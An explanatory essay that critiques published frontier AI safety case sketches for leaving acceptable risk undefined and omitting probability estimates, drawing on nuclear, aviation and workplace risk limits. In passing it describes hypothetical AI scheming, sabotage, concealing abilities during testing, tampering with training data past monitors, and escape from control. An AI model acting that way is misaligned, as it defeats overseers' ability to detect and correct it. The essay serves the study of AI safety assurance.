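# Undefined acceptable risk and missing probability estimates in frontier AI safety case sketches

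## Safety cases, sketches and criteria for acceptable risk

A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and other machinery whose failure can kill people. The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024, researchers, companies and government institutes have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Much of what they have published consists of sketches, which outline such arguments with some of the evidence hypothetical or missing. Many sketches conclude that the risk is "acceptable", or that a system "could not" cause severe harm, often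 without setting an acceptable level of risk or estimating the probability of harm.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance used to mean showing that a product followed the design rules for its type. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics said the old approach gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them that it is safe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a Ministry of Defence definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

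Suppose a water company wants an AI system to control the chlorine at a treatment works that supplies a town of 200,000 people. Too little chlorine lets bacteria through, and too much is poisonous. The *top-level claim*, the conclusion that the safety case has to establish, is that the AI system is acceptably safe to run at this works. The company's engineers break it into smaller claims: the system rarely orders a wrong dose, an alarm catches the wrong doses, and staff can shut the pumps before bad water reaches the town. The *evidence* is test logs, alarm records and timings from drills. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, such as why results from tests run over one summer should also apply to river water in January.

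People new to safety cases tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticize one AI template for placing evidence directly under a claim with no reasoning in between. Without the reasoning, a reviewer has nowhere to look for a *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. In the waterworks example, a defeater might be that the alarm and the dosing system read the same sensor, so one faulty sensor would disable both.

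Buhl and colleagues list two further components. The *scope* states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the version of the system and the safeguards in place. The *objectives* state what "safe enough" means, so a definition of acceptable risk would naturally belong there.

Safety cases for AI often rely on the *inability argument* that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Developers usually support this argument by testing a model against *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Because these thresholds measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses, Buhl and colleagues ask developers to also explain why a system below them does not pose unacceptable risk.

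When a safety case supports a real decision, the developer writes it, someone else inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system goes ahead. No such decision depends on a sketch. AISI explains that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's because the science is missing, so its sketches assume the results of future experiments and guess at many details. AISI told readers not to expect high confidence from the 2024 sketches. Buhl and colleagues give a similar warning about their own illustration, and do not claim that a case modelled on it would be sound even for near-term systems.

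Much of the evidence missing from a safety case sketch is excusable because it is only a sketch. A missing definition of acceptable risk is a different problem, because experiments cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

### What "acceptable" leaves open

*Risk* combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. *Severity* is the size of the harm if it happens, such as an illness, one death or a thousand deaths. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. At the waterworks, it is the risk that a wrong dose gets past both the alarm and the staff. A *risk acceptance criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which level of risk is acceptable. A *risk threshold* is a risk acceptance criterion expressed as a probability and a severity.

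Two reviewers might disagree about the water company's conclusion that "the risk is acceptable". More test logs may not help, because the reviewers may agree about the tests but have different harms in mind, such as upset stomachs and deaths. If the harm is specified as death, they still need a probability and the period it covers. A chance of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to about 1 in 50 over twenty years of operation. They also need to know how many people bear the risk. If every customer runs a risk of 1 in a million a year, the town of 200,000 should expect one death every five years on average, while a village of 500 should expect one every two thousand years.

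Reviewers could test this version of the criterion: *in any one year, the probability that a dosing fault at this works kills ten or more of its 200,000 customers must be below 1 in 100,000*. It specifies the harm, probability, period and exposed population. Even reviewers who think the limit too lax or too strict can ask whether the system meets it.

The company might prefer to report *marginal risk*, the risk that the system adds relative to a chosen baseline, here perhaps the human operators it replaces. This is a legitimate measure, but the company would still need a criterion for acceptable risk. If the human operators were dangerous, an AI system could add no risk and still leave the town with more than anyone should accept.

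### Levels that regulators have set

Other industries have faced the same question, and in several of them a public body has written down an answer.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Great Britain, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). For workers, HSE puts the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. Where the public has to bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the boundary is 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for either group. Even when a risk is below the upper limit, a further British rule requires operators to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable".

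HSE describes these figures as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits rarely have an effect in practice. In 1999/2000, accidents killed about 1 in 21,000 workers in construction, a fairly dangerous trade. The framework still applies in substance. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was moving the text to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

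HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit goes back to a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements.

The same system can be acceptable under one kind of limit and intolerable under the other, so the result depends on which criterion somebody chose beforehand. Imagine that the waterworks can fail in only one way, which would kill 200 of its 200,000 customers together about once in a thousand years. Each customer's chance of death is then 1 in a million a year, the upper limit of the broadly acceptable range. But the accident is five times more frequent than HSE's limit for mass deaths allows. HSE wrote that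 limit for major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit very different hazards, so this comparison only illustrates the arithmetic.

The aviation figure is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour. It applies to any "catastrophic failure condition", a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it as guidance on a rule that such failures must be "extremely improbable", and the history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) shows where it came from. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that the new aircraft should do better than that tenth, which is 1 in 10 million. Checking every hazard against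 a combined total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the total equally among them:

10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

The 10⁻⁹ figure is therefore a share of a risk budget, based on a rough estimate and a round assumption. It does not mean that an airliner crashes once in a billion hours, and the FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it rejects a calculated 10⁻⁹ where experience indicates that the failure can happen. It adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that safety in service has remained acceptable.

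Nuclear power went for decades without a stated level of acceptable risk. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that safety depended, among other things, on reducing the probability of accidents "to an acceptable minimum". It gave no figure, and nobody then had the methods to calculate one. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025, describes what followed. A full method for estimating a reactor's risk became available in 1975. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee urged it to set quantitative safety goals. The NRC settled on its final goals in 1986.

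These goals define acceptable risk relative to the risks people already face. For an average individual within one mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, for example, the annual risk from reactor accidents should be no more than 1 in 2 million. The commission reasoned that at this ratio people living nearby would have no special cause for concern. It did not make the goals a substitute for its regulations or the sole basis for licensing a plant.

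None of these figures would transfer directly to an AI system. HSE counts deaths per person per year, the FAA counts failures per flight hour and per failure condition, and the NRC uses a fraction of the background risk around a fixed site. An AI system that millions of people reach over the internet has no site boundary and no flight hours, so anyone setting a criterion for it would have to choose the units as well as the number. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative criterion, under which risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

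### Limit, estimate and confidence

Three numbers are easy to confuse here. The *limit* is the highest risk the criterion allows. The *estimate* is a calculation of the risk the system poses. *Confidence* is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing a claim, here that the risk is below the limit.

At the waterworks, the limit on the probability of ten or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose the company's analysts estimate that probability at 1 in 400,000 a year, well below the limit. The estimate could come from twenty years of records at fifty similar works or from one engineer's spreadsheet. A sensible reviewer would have far more confidence in it in the first case, even though the limit and the estimate are the same in both.

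If a reviewer is 90 per cent confident that a risk is below a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, there remains a 10 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, which is different from a 10 per cent chance that people die. The overall risk depends on how wrong the claim might be. If the true risk in that case were 1 in 1,000 a year, the average over both possibilities would be about 1 in 10,000, or ten times the limit. Nearly all of that average would come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. When the limit is very low, modest doubt about the argument can therefore matter more than the risk estimate. A developer who writes only "we are highly confident that the risk is acceptable" reports a level of confidence but omits both the limit and the estimate.

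Regulators distinguish between the criterion for acceptable risk, the estimate of risk and the uncertainty in that estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean estimates with its safety goals, but said in 1986 that using a mean does not remove the need to quantify and understand the important uncertainties, some of which come from limited experience of severe accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. It expects applicants to justify their assumptions, data and methods.

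Buhl and colleagues partly make the same separation in their AI illustration. They place the limit of 1 in 10 million under the objectives, and under the arguments they ask the developer to explain how confident it is that each claim is true and that the objectives have been met. The evidence they list includes capability evaluations, a report from outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to its abilities, but it does not include an estimate of the probability to compare with the limit.

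## What the published sketches say about acceptable risk

The illustration by Buhl and colleagues sets a numerical limit on risk but does not estimate the risk. Four other sketches from 2024 and 2025 have no numerical limit. Some use "acceptable" without defining it, some claim that a harm cannot happen, and some put a symbol where the number should go. Several do more than one of these.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The paper came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) deals with *scheming*, which it defines as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

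In the same year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, about sabotage by models at ASL-4, a future level in the company's safety policy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and argues that training has made the agent honest enough for the job. AISI and the research group Redwood Research have also published a sketch about keeping an untrusted model under control. It concludes, in similarly general terms, that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

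| Sketch | Top-level claim | Harm | Limit | Probability of harm | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, illustrative case (2024) | "The AI system does not pose unacceptable risk in the deployment context" | An event with at least 1,000 deaths | Below 1 in 10 million a year | None | No claim that such a case would be sound, "even for near-term systems" |
| Goemans and colleagues, cyber template (2024) | "there is no unacceptable cyber risk" | Damage to health, property, the environment or rights through a cyberattack; no size | None; the authors chose a qualitative threshold | None | A proof of concept that "does not guarantee safety" |
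| Balesni and colleagues, scheming example (2024) | "Deployment of the agent does not pose unacceptable risk within its 1 year lifetime" | Examples, from delayed safety research to a released pathogen; no size | None | An invented 0.75 per cent chance that an attempted attack succeeds | Many assumptions still lack convincing support |
| Anthropic, three sketches (2024) | Risk from sabotage incidents is "very low"; the model "will not" do certain other things | Three kinds of sabotage; no size | None; Anthropic declines to set one | None; one bound reads X and Y per cent | None of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk" |
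| Buhl and colleagues, debate sketch (2025) | The agent is "sufficiently honest that it will not cause unacceptable outcomes" | False research, malicious code or escape of the agent; no size | None; symbols without values | None | The argument "is not strong with current techniques" |

The complaint about missing limits is therefore true of four of the five sketches. All five identify the kinds of harm they cover, but those four don't specify the size of the harm.

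Even the exception, the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, counts only deaths. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe a catastrophe as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 billion of property and killed nobody would be a catastrophe by their description but would not count against the limit.

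### Four versions of one conclusion

Goemans and colleagues word the conclusion of their cyber case in several ways. At the top of the template, the conclusion is that there is no *unacceptable* cyber risk. In the introduction, it is that the system does not cause "a significant increase in cyber risk". Their example of how to break down a claim starts with the claim that the system "poses no cyber risk", and their example of a high-level claim is that it "cannot uplift cyberattackers" (make them more capable).

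A developer could meet one of these standards and fail another. Criminals already carry out cyberattacks without AI, so a system might add very little to a total risk that was already unacceptable. "A significant increase" refers to marginal risk, so it needs a baseline and a definition of "significant". "No cyber risk" needs no definition, but hardly any useful computer system could meet it. "Cannot uplift" refers to the system's ability and doesn't specify how many people would use that ability or what damage they would do.

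The definitions in the appendix do not specify which version applies. They cover injury, damage to property or the environment, and interference with the fundamental rights of a person or organisation, so they include harms ranging from one person's stolen medical records to a national power cut.

### The cyber template from claim to evidence

The template is a tree in which the top claim divides into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The top claim is qualitative and the evidence consists largely of test scores, so at some level between them an idea of acceptable risk has to be translated into a passing score.

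The top-level claim, that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, needs a full risk acceptance criterion. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet measure reliably against a numerical one. They also assume that someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the system's benefits into account. The AI Security Institute also says in its summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that the paper does not consider what thresholds might be appropriate.

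One level down, a complete safety case would have separate branches for different dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. The sketch includes a claim that these risks, even if each is acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable total. It is good that the sketch states this claim openly, since it is easy to assume without noticing. But nobody can check the claim without a limit for the total. If three branches were each just under a limit meant for the whole system, the total risk could be nearly three times that limit. The British regulators who worked on Concorde dealt with this problem by setting a total first and dividing it among the possible failures.

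The cyber branch then splits into conventional attacks, which resemble those that security experts already know, and novel ones. The developer can't test a model in advance for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it instead promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case, and take the system offline in an emergency. The sketch does not define how much harm counts as an emergency. It lists two defeaters: the harm might come faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. The first calls for an estimate of the probability that serious harm occurs before the response takes effect. The second is a good reason to set the emergency threshold before release, when the developer does not yet have customers to lose.

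The template further divides conventional attacks into *risk models*, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. "Uplift" means that the system raises the attacker to a higher tier on a seven-tier scale that runs from a complete novice to a well-resourced state. The next tier above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who might have one to three years of professional experience.

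Developers are supposed to identify the "unacceptable" risk models, but they can't do that without knowing what is unacceptable. They also need a probability, because making someone more skilled causes harm only if that person attacks something. Suppose that 100 non-experts a year try to break into waterworks. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a poisoning, there will be an average of one poisoning every thousand years. If an AI system raises each attacker's chance to 1 in 10,000, there will be one every hundred years. To decide whether that increase is acceptable, developers need the number of attackers, the number of deaths and a limit, but the template has no place for any of these.

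The seven tiers also miss risks that come only from an increase in the number of attacks. An AI system that let existing criminals launch ten times as many attacks, at the same level of skill, would not move anyone up a tier. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

To save effort, the sketch has developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, which demand the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that if the system cannot help with those, another area is unlikely to be of high concern. This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on a probability that the sketch does not state, and a reviewer would want to know how unlikely "unlikely" is when the missed risk could be an attack on the power grid.

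Next the developer picks *proxy tasks*, exercises that stand in for real attacks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a tester hides a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to find it. The claims at the bottom of the tree are about the results, for example that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on a set of these challenges. The developer sets the baseline for each tier by watching how people in that tier perform, or by asking experts to guess.

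This baseline is the closest thing to a limit in the template, but it is a threshold for capability rather than risk. Two systems could get the same score, just under the baseline, even if one had a thousand vetted users and the other had a hundred million anonymous ones. The scores would support the same claim, but the risks would be very different. In practice, whoever sets the pass mark decides how much risk to accept, whether or not they think of it that way.

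The last step concerns errors in the tests. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or real attackers may have better data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting "sufficiently conservative" capability thresholds, so that a model that performs somewhat better in the real world than in testing would still be harmless. How large the margin should be depends on how often one is prepared to be wrong and how bad an error would be, just as a bridge's safety margin depends on the load it has to carry.

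The authors also acknowledge that treating each claim as either established or not is a weakness. They propose that later work assign probabilities to the claims and carry these through the tree. That would be an improvement, but it would measure confidence in the argument and still leave out the probability of a damaging cyberattack.

### A probability with no limit to compare it with

Balesni and colleagues get closer to an estimate. They suggest breaking down the probability that an AI system causes an unacceptable outcome through scheming as follows:

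P(unacceptable outcome through scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

They give no values for a real system and do not think a safety case has to end in a number, but they do give a value for part of the last factor in their fictional example. In it, a company wants an AI agent to prepare training data for other models. The danger is that the agent tampers with the data so that a customer's model later misdirects payments. Without safeguards, the agent succeeds in about half of the trial attacks.

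With safeguards, automated checks miss 1 per cent of the attacks. Human reviewers then miss 0.5 per cent of those that the checks pass on to them:

1% + (99% × 0.5%) = 1.495%

Half of the undetected attacks fail because the agent makes a mistake, which leaves about a 0.75 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. The judge of the exercise decides this is acceptable.

In the example, the judge accepts the risk after seeing the result, and nobody has set a limit. It is unclear whether the judge would also have accepted 2 or 5 per cent. It is also unclear how much money is at stake, and a 0.75 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars is much less serious than the same chance of losing a billion.

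The 0.75 per cent figure is the chance that an attack succeeds *if the agent attempts one*, not the overall risk from the agent. In a separate set of 1,000 trial situations in the example, the agent behaves badly in at most 0.1 per cent. Balesni and colleagues use this only as supporting evidence and do not multiply the two figures, because they consider arguments about an AI system's intentions too immature to rely on heavily. This cautious choice makes 0.75 per cent something like a worst case for this one threat.

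The full claim covers every threat over a year. It rests on the reasoning that if none of the individual risks is unacceptable, the overall risk is acceptable too. But if there were ten independent threats, each with a 0.75 per cent chance of coming about, the chance of at least one would be about 7 per cent. The argument works only if someone sets the limit for each threat low enough to keep the total risk acceptable.

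The 0.75 per cent figure is 75,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million in the illustration by Buhl and colleagues. The two numbers don't conflict, because the first is a conditional probability of misdirected payments and the second is an annual probability of a thousand deaths. But both sketches conclude that the risk is not "unacceptable", and a reader who saw only the conclusions could not tell that the figures behind them were so far apart.

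The examples of unacceptable outcomes that Balesni and colleagues list also vary in severity. They include an AI system releasing a pathogen, an AI system significantly delaying AI safety research, and evaluators wrongly rating a system's hacking ability as a medium risk. The wrong rating harms nobody by itself but may lead to harm later. A single limit on "unacceptable outcomes" could hardly suit all three, so a developer would probably need a separate limit for each level of severity.

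The example does specify a period, the agent's one-year lifetime. That period doesn't cover all the danger the paper describes, which includes the damage that scheming could do during training and testing, before any release. Feakins and colleagues similarly note that engineers in other industries maintain safety cases from the start of development until the system is taken out of service.

### Claims that something cannot happen

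A developer who could show that a harm was impossible would not need to say how much of it was acceptable, because zero risk meets any limit. This may be part of why absolute claims are appealing. Anthropic has its imaginary developer defend three claims. The first, that the overall risk from sabotage incidents is "very low", is a matter of degree. The other two are absolute: the model "will not be able to" conceal its abilities or motives in certain ways during testing, and it "will not undermine the protocols in which it is being used".

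Tests cannot support claims as strong as these. If a model passed all of 1,000 independent, perfectly realistic tests, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a failure does and how often the model runs. "Cannot" therefore has to mean "is very unlikely to", which requires the limit on acceptable risk that the sketches leave out.

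The people who write these claims don't believe that the risk is zero. Anthropic thinks it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, and says that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues explain that they treat each claim as true or false for simplicity, and that a real safety case should preferably express claims as probabilities. Their wording still deserves criticism, because a developer who copies it into a real safety case could easily leave out the explanation.

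One of the main claims in the debate sketch is that the system "cannot cause unacceptable outcomes" at a given error rate. The wording is absolute, but "unacceptable" is undefined, so readers can't tell exactly which outcomes the claim rules out.

### Limits left as blanks

Anthropic says at the outset that it will not specify a target risk threshold or probability bounds, because they would depend on information that nobody has yet. Its second sketch uses placeholders for some of these figures. In that sketch, the hypothetical developer concludes that even a malign model could not have more than an X per cent chance of doing something consequential without also having more than a Y per cent chance of being caught.

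Values for X and Y would still not define acceptable risk. They describe a trade-off between success and detection, and the word "consequential" does not specify how serious the outcome would be. If X were 1 and Y were 50, the claim would be that a model with more than a 1 per cent chance of doing something consequential would also have more than a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could do if it succeeded.

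The same sketch has other gaps that are harder to see. The developer reports two error rates and adds only that "Both values are in the acceptable range", without giving the range. It also treats the chance of sabotage by some older models as "negligible". Anthropic acknowledges one such gap when discussing a contest between attackers and defenders meant to validate the first sketch. It says it is not clear where to set the threshold for a win.

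Of the published sketches, the debate sketch most carefully defines the quantities it leaves without values. Buhl and colleagues use ε for the share of the agent's actions or answers that are wrong during use, ε′ for the smaller share at the end of training, and Z for the smallest number of bad actions that would be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The agent works in separate runs of, for instance, 12 hours, and they argue that it will not make enough errors in one run to reach Z. They assume pessimistically that each error does as much damage as it could.

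An example shows what the symbols can do. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1 per cent:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 errors per run on average

If Z is 5, the argument fails. If Z is 20, the average number of errors per run is well below it, but if errors occur at random, about 1 run in 290 would still have 20 or more. At two runs a day, that would happen two or three times a year, and it could happen more often if errors tended to cluster. So even a reader with values for ε and Z would need to know how many such runs a year are acceptable.

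The authors anticipate part of this. They propose to use probability distributions for the error rate and for Z, and in a footnote they outline a version that measures losses instead of sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. In that version the total loss, compared with what a fully aligned system would achieve, grows no faster than

ρk√T + ρε′T

where T is the number of steps the system takes, k is the delay before the next round of retraining, and ρ is the most that any single decision can cost. The second part is the error rate times the number of steps times the worst loss per step. With ρ, severity enters the calculation, which the main version of the argument lacks. But the formula holds only up to a constant factor, so it describes how the loss grows and does not say how large it is. The authors give no value for ρ, and they describe a suitable setting as one where ρk is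 "small" relative to everything at stake.

They also list the difficulty of knowing what level of systematic error among the human judges is "low enough" as a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the safety case. This is a smaller version of the same problem, the missing criterion for acceptable risk. Stating the gap openly is more useful than writing "acceptable", because a reader can see exactly where a number is needed and try different values.

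### What the authors disclaim

All five sketches carry warnings, most of which concern the evidence. Balesni and colleagues say their outline omits the evidence a real case would need, and that satisfying many of the assumptions is still an open research problem. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty because they do not know what would go in them. They work through only one of their three threats in detail, the production of false research.

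Anthropic qualifies its sketches more heavily than the others do. It describes them as hypothetical, says that nothing in them is "a commitment or a plan", and attributes specific claims to the post's author rather than to the company. It also expects a full safety case to contain "far more detailed quantitative assessments" and to run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic therefore did not offer the qualitative sketches as a model for a finished safety case, which is relevant to the complaint that they lack numbers.

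A warning about the evidence does not excuse a missing criterion for acceptable risk. Both Goemans et al. and Anthropic deserve credit for telling the reader that they have not set an acceptable level of risk, in addition to disclaiming their evidence. In the scheming example, however, a judge accepts a number, and the reader could easily assume that the decision was based on a standard.

### Newer work and stronger models

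The sketches that rely on inability arguments date from 2024 and were written for weaker models than those of late 2026. Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best publicly known agents could carry out tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and in some cases longer ones. The fictional agent in their example could do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work, and they expected leading developers to have such systems by early 2026. In the example, the developer tries two inability arguments and abandons both because the agent is too capable.

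AISI foresaw the same problem for the cyber template, which it considered a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It warned that confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Near a threshold, it matters more whether the tests reflect real danger and whether the threshold is in the right place. The choice of risk criterion could also decide the outcome for a model that scores just below the apprentice baseline, whereas a model far below it might be safe under almost any reasonable criterion. The template's lack of a defined criterion therefore matters more now than it did in 2024.

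By late 2025 at least one company had experience making a safety case for a real system. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and set out nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, and that real deployments had constraints that hypothetical exercises missed. Google DeepMind has also made an inability argument about scheming, and an example safety case for misuse safeguards includes an attempt to estimate the harm.

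*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a library of templates, gives limits a more prominent place. It includes one pattern for accepting risk using thresholds and another for arguing about marginal risk when there are no known correct answers to check the system against. In the threshold pattern, the top-level claim is that the system meets a set of defined safety thresholds. These are given as placeholders, T1 to Tn, and developers who use the pattern still have to determine the values.

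## The case for keeping sketches qualitative

A defender of leaving these values blank could argue that nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI system is safe, so researchers should first find out what such an argument would look like and where it fails. On this view, a number would add little at this stage. The accidents that might provide data for it have not happened, attackers will change their methods after it is calculated, and researchers have no mandate to decide how many deaths the public should accept. Developers can, however, test what a model can do today, and a clear argument from those tests is more useful than an invented probability.

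Only some of these reasons appear in the sketches, mostly in a sentence or two. A defender of qualitative sketches has to add the points about adapting attackers and misleading precision. A good reason for not estimating a risk also may not justify leaving "acceptable" undefined.

### Showing the shape of an argument

AISI publishes sketches to find out what a safety case would need. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues call sketches "our best guesses" about how to argue for a particular system, and describe templates as rough arguments that someone can fill in. On this view, a missing risk limit is a blank that can be filled in later. If the water company changed its limit from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in a million, its engineers would still argue from the same claims about the doses, the alarm and the staff.

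The post accompanied Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, which outlines open research questions about method. The post lists several, including how to specify the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Both present the missing quantities as unfinished research, and neither claims that a safety case can do without them.

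This is a complete excuse for a missing estimate. A sketch with hypothetical evidence can only have a hypothetical estimate. It is a weaker excuse for a missing criterion, because the limit can change the shape of the argument. Suppose that the dosing system orders a dangerous dose once every ten years, and that the alarm misses 1 in 100 of them:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per year

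If the limit for dangerous doses reaching the town is 1 in 100 a year, the argument is complete. If it is 1 in 100,000, the company needs another safeguard that catches at least 99 per cent of what the alarm misses, and it has to argue that the two safeguards do not fail together. Nobody would know to add this new branch to the argument without a limit in mind.

AISI gives a good argument for guessing. It wants sketches to go into detail "even if that requires significant guessing", because people can check a detailed sketch for holes more easily than a general one. The same argument applies to a guessed risk limit. Buhl and colleagues added one to their 2024 illustration in a single line, and nobody could mistake it for official policy.

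### Authors who want a limit

Several of the people who developed this approach want finished safety cases to include a limit on acceptable risk. AISI's researchers built on the types of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). That paper defines a safety case as an argument that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe while in use is below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines AI safety cases in much the same way.

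Clymer and colleagues also advise regulators to set a lower maximum probability for worse outcomes. They borrow a table from the International Civil Aviation Organization that crosses five levels of probability with five levels of severity. In an AI version, the severity levels might start at 10 to 100 deaths and end at "total human disempowerment."

They are less firm about the estimate. Developers may "optionally" assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine them. For two claims that must both hold, the rule is:

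P(A and B) = P(A, if B holds) × P(B)

Leaving probability estimates optional is understandable. If an argument needs ten claims, and each is 99 per cent likely to hold provided the others do, all ten hold with a probability of about 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent is at best a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, since a false claim need not lead to a disaster. But that ceiling is a hundred times the 0.1 per cent limit, so after a lot of work the developer still couldn't tell whether the risk was below the limit. Still, if acceptable risk is defined as a probability below a threshold, the developer needs some estimate or upper bound, even if they get it another way.

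Buhl and colleagues (2024) write that early safety cases may have broad, qualitative objectives, cover only a few kinds of risk, or use capability thresholds as a substitute for measuring risk directly. They add that the objectives should probably move towards direct measurement as methods improve.

Both papers offer their limits only as examples. Clymer and colleagues describe a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. For a system in use for one year, their limit of 1 in 1,000 is about 10,000 times as high as the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example.

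### Who may decide what is tolerable

One argument for keeping sketches qualitative is that neither a developer nor AISI has the standing to decide what risk the public should bear, so both are right not to try. A developer earns money by releasing its system, while many of the people at risk may never use it. AISI is a research body, not a regulator. By contrast, the limit on the risk of mass deaths in British industry goes back to a judgement by ministers, who answer to voters.

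Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else has already settled how much risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind has said that society should define severe harm. Buhl and colleagues note that where the law requires a safety case, regulators usually set its objectives. They add that developers can also choose the objectives, and that reviewers should then examine the choice.

Developers' lack of standing to decide what risk is acceptable is a reason to leave out the acceptable-risk criterion, but not the probability estimate. How likely a harm is, given a system and its users, is a question of fact, and Buhl and colleagues point out that developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do.

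By the same argument, a developer with no authority to say how much risk is tolerable also has no authority to call a risk acceptable, since that is the same judgement without a number. The developer could instead state that the probability of ten or more deaths is below 1 in 100,000 a year and let the regulator decide whether that is acceptable. Or it could report that the system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 but not one of 1 in a million. Both statements leave the decision about acceptable risk to others, whereas a claim of "no unacceptable risk" does so only if the sketch names the person or body that set the standard.

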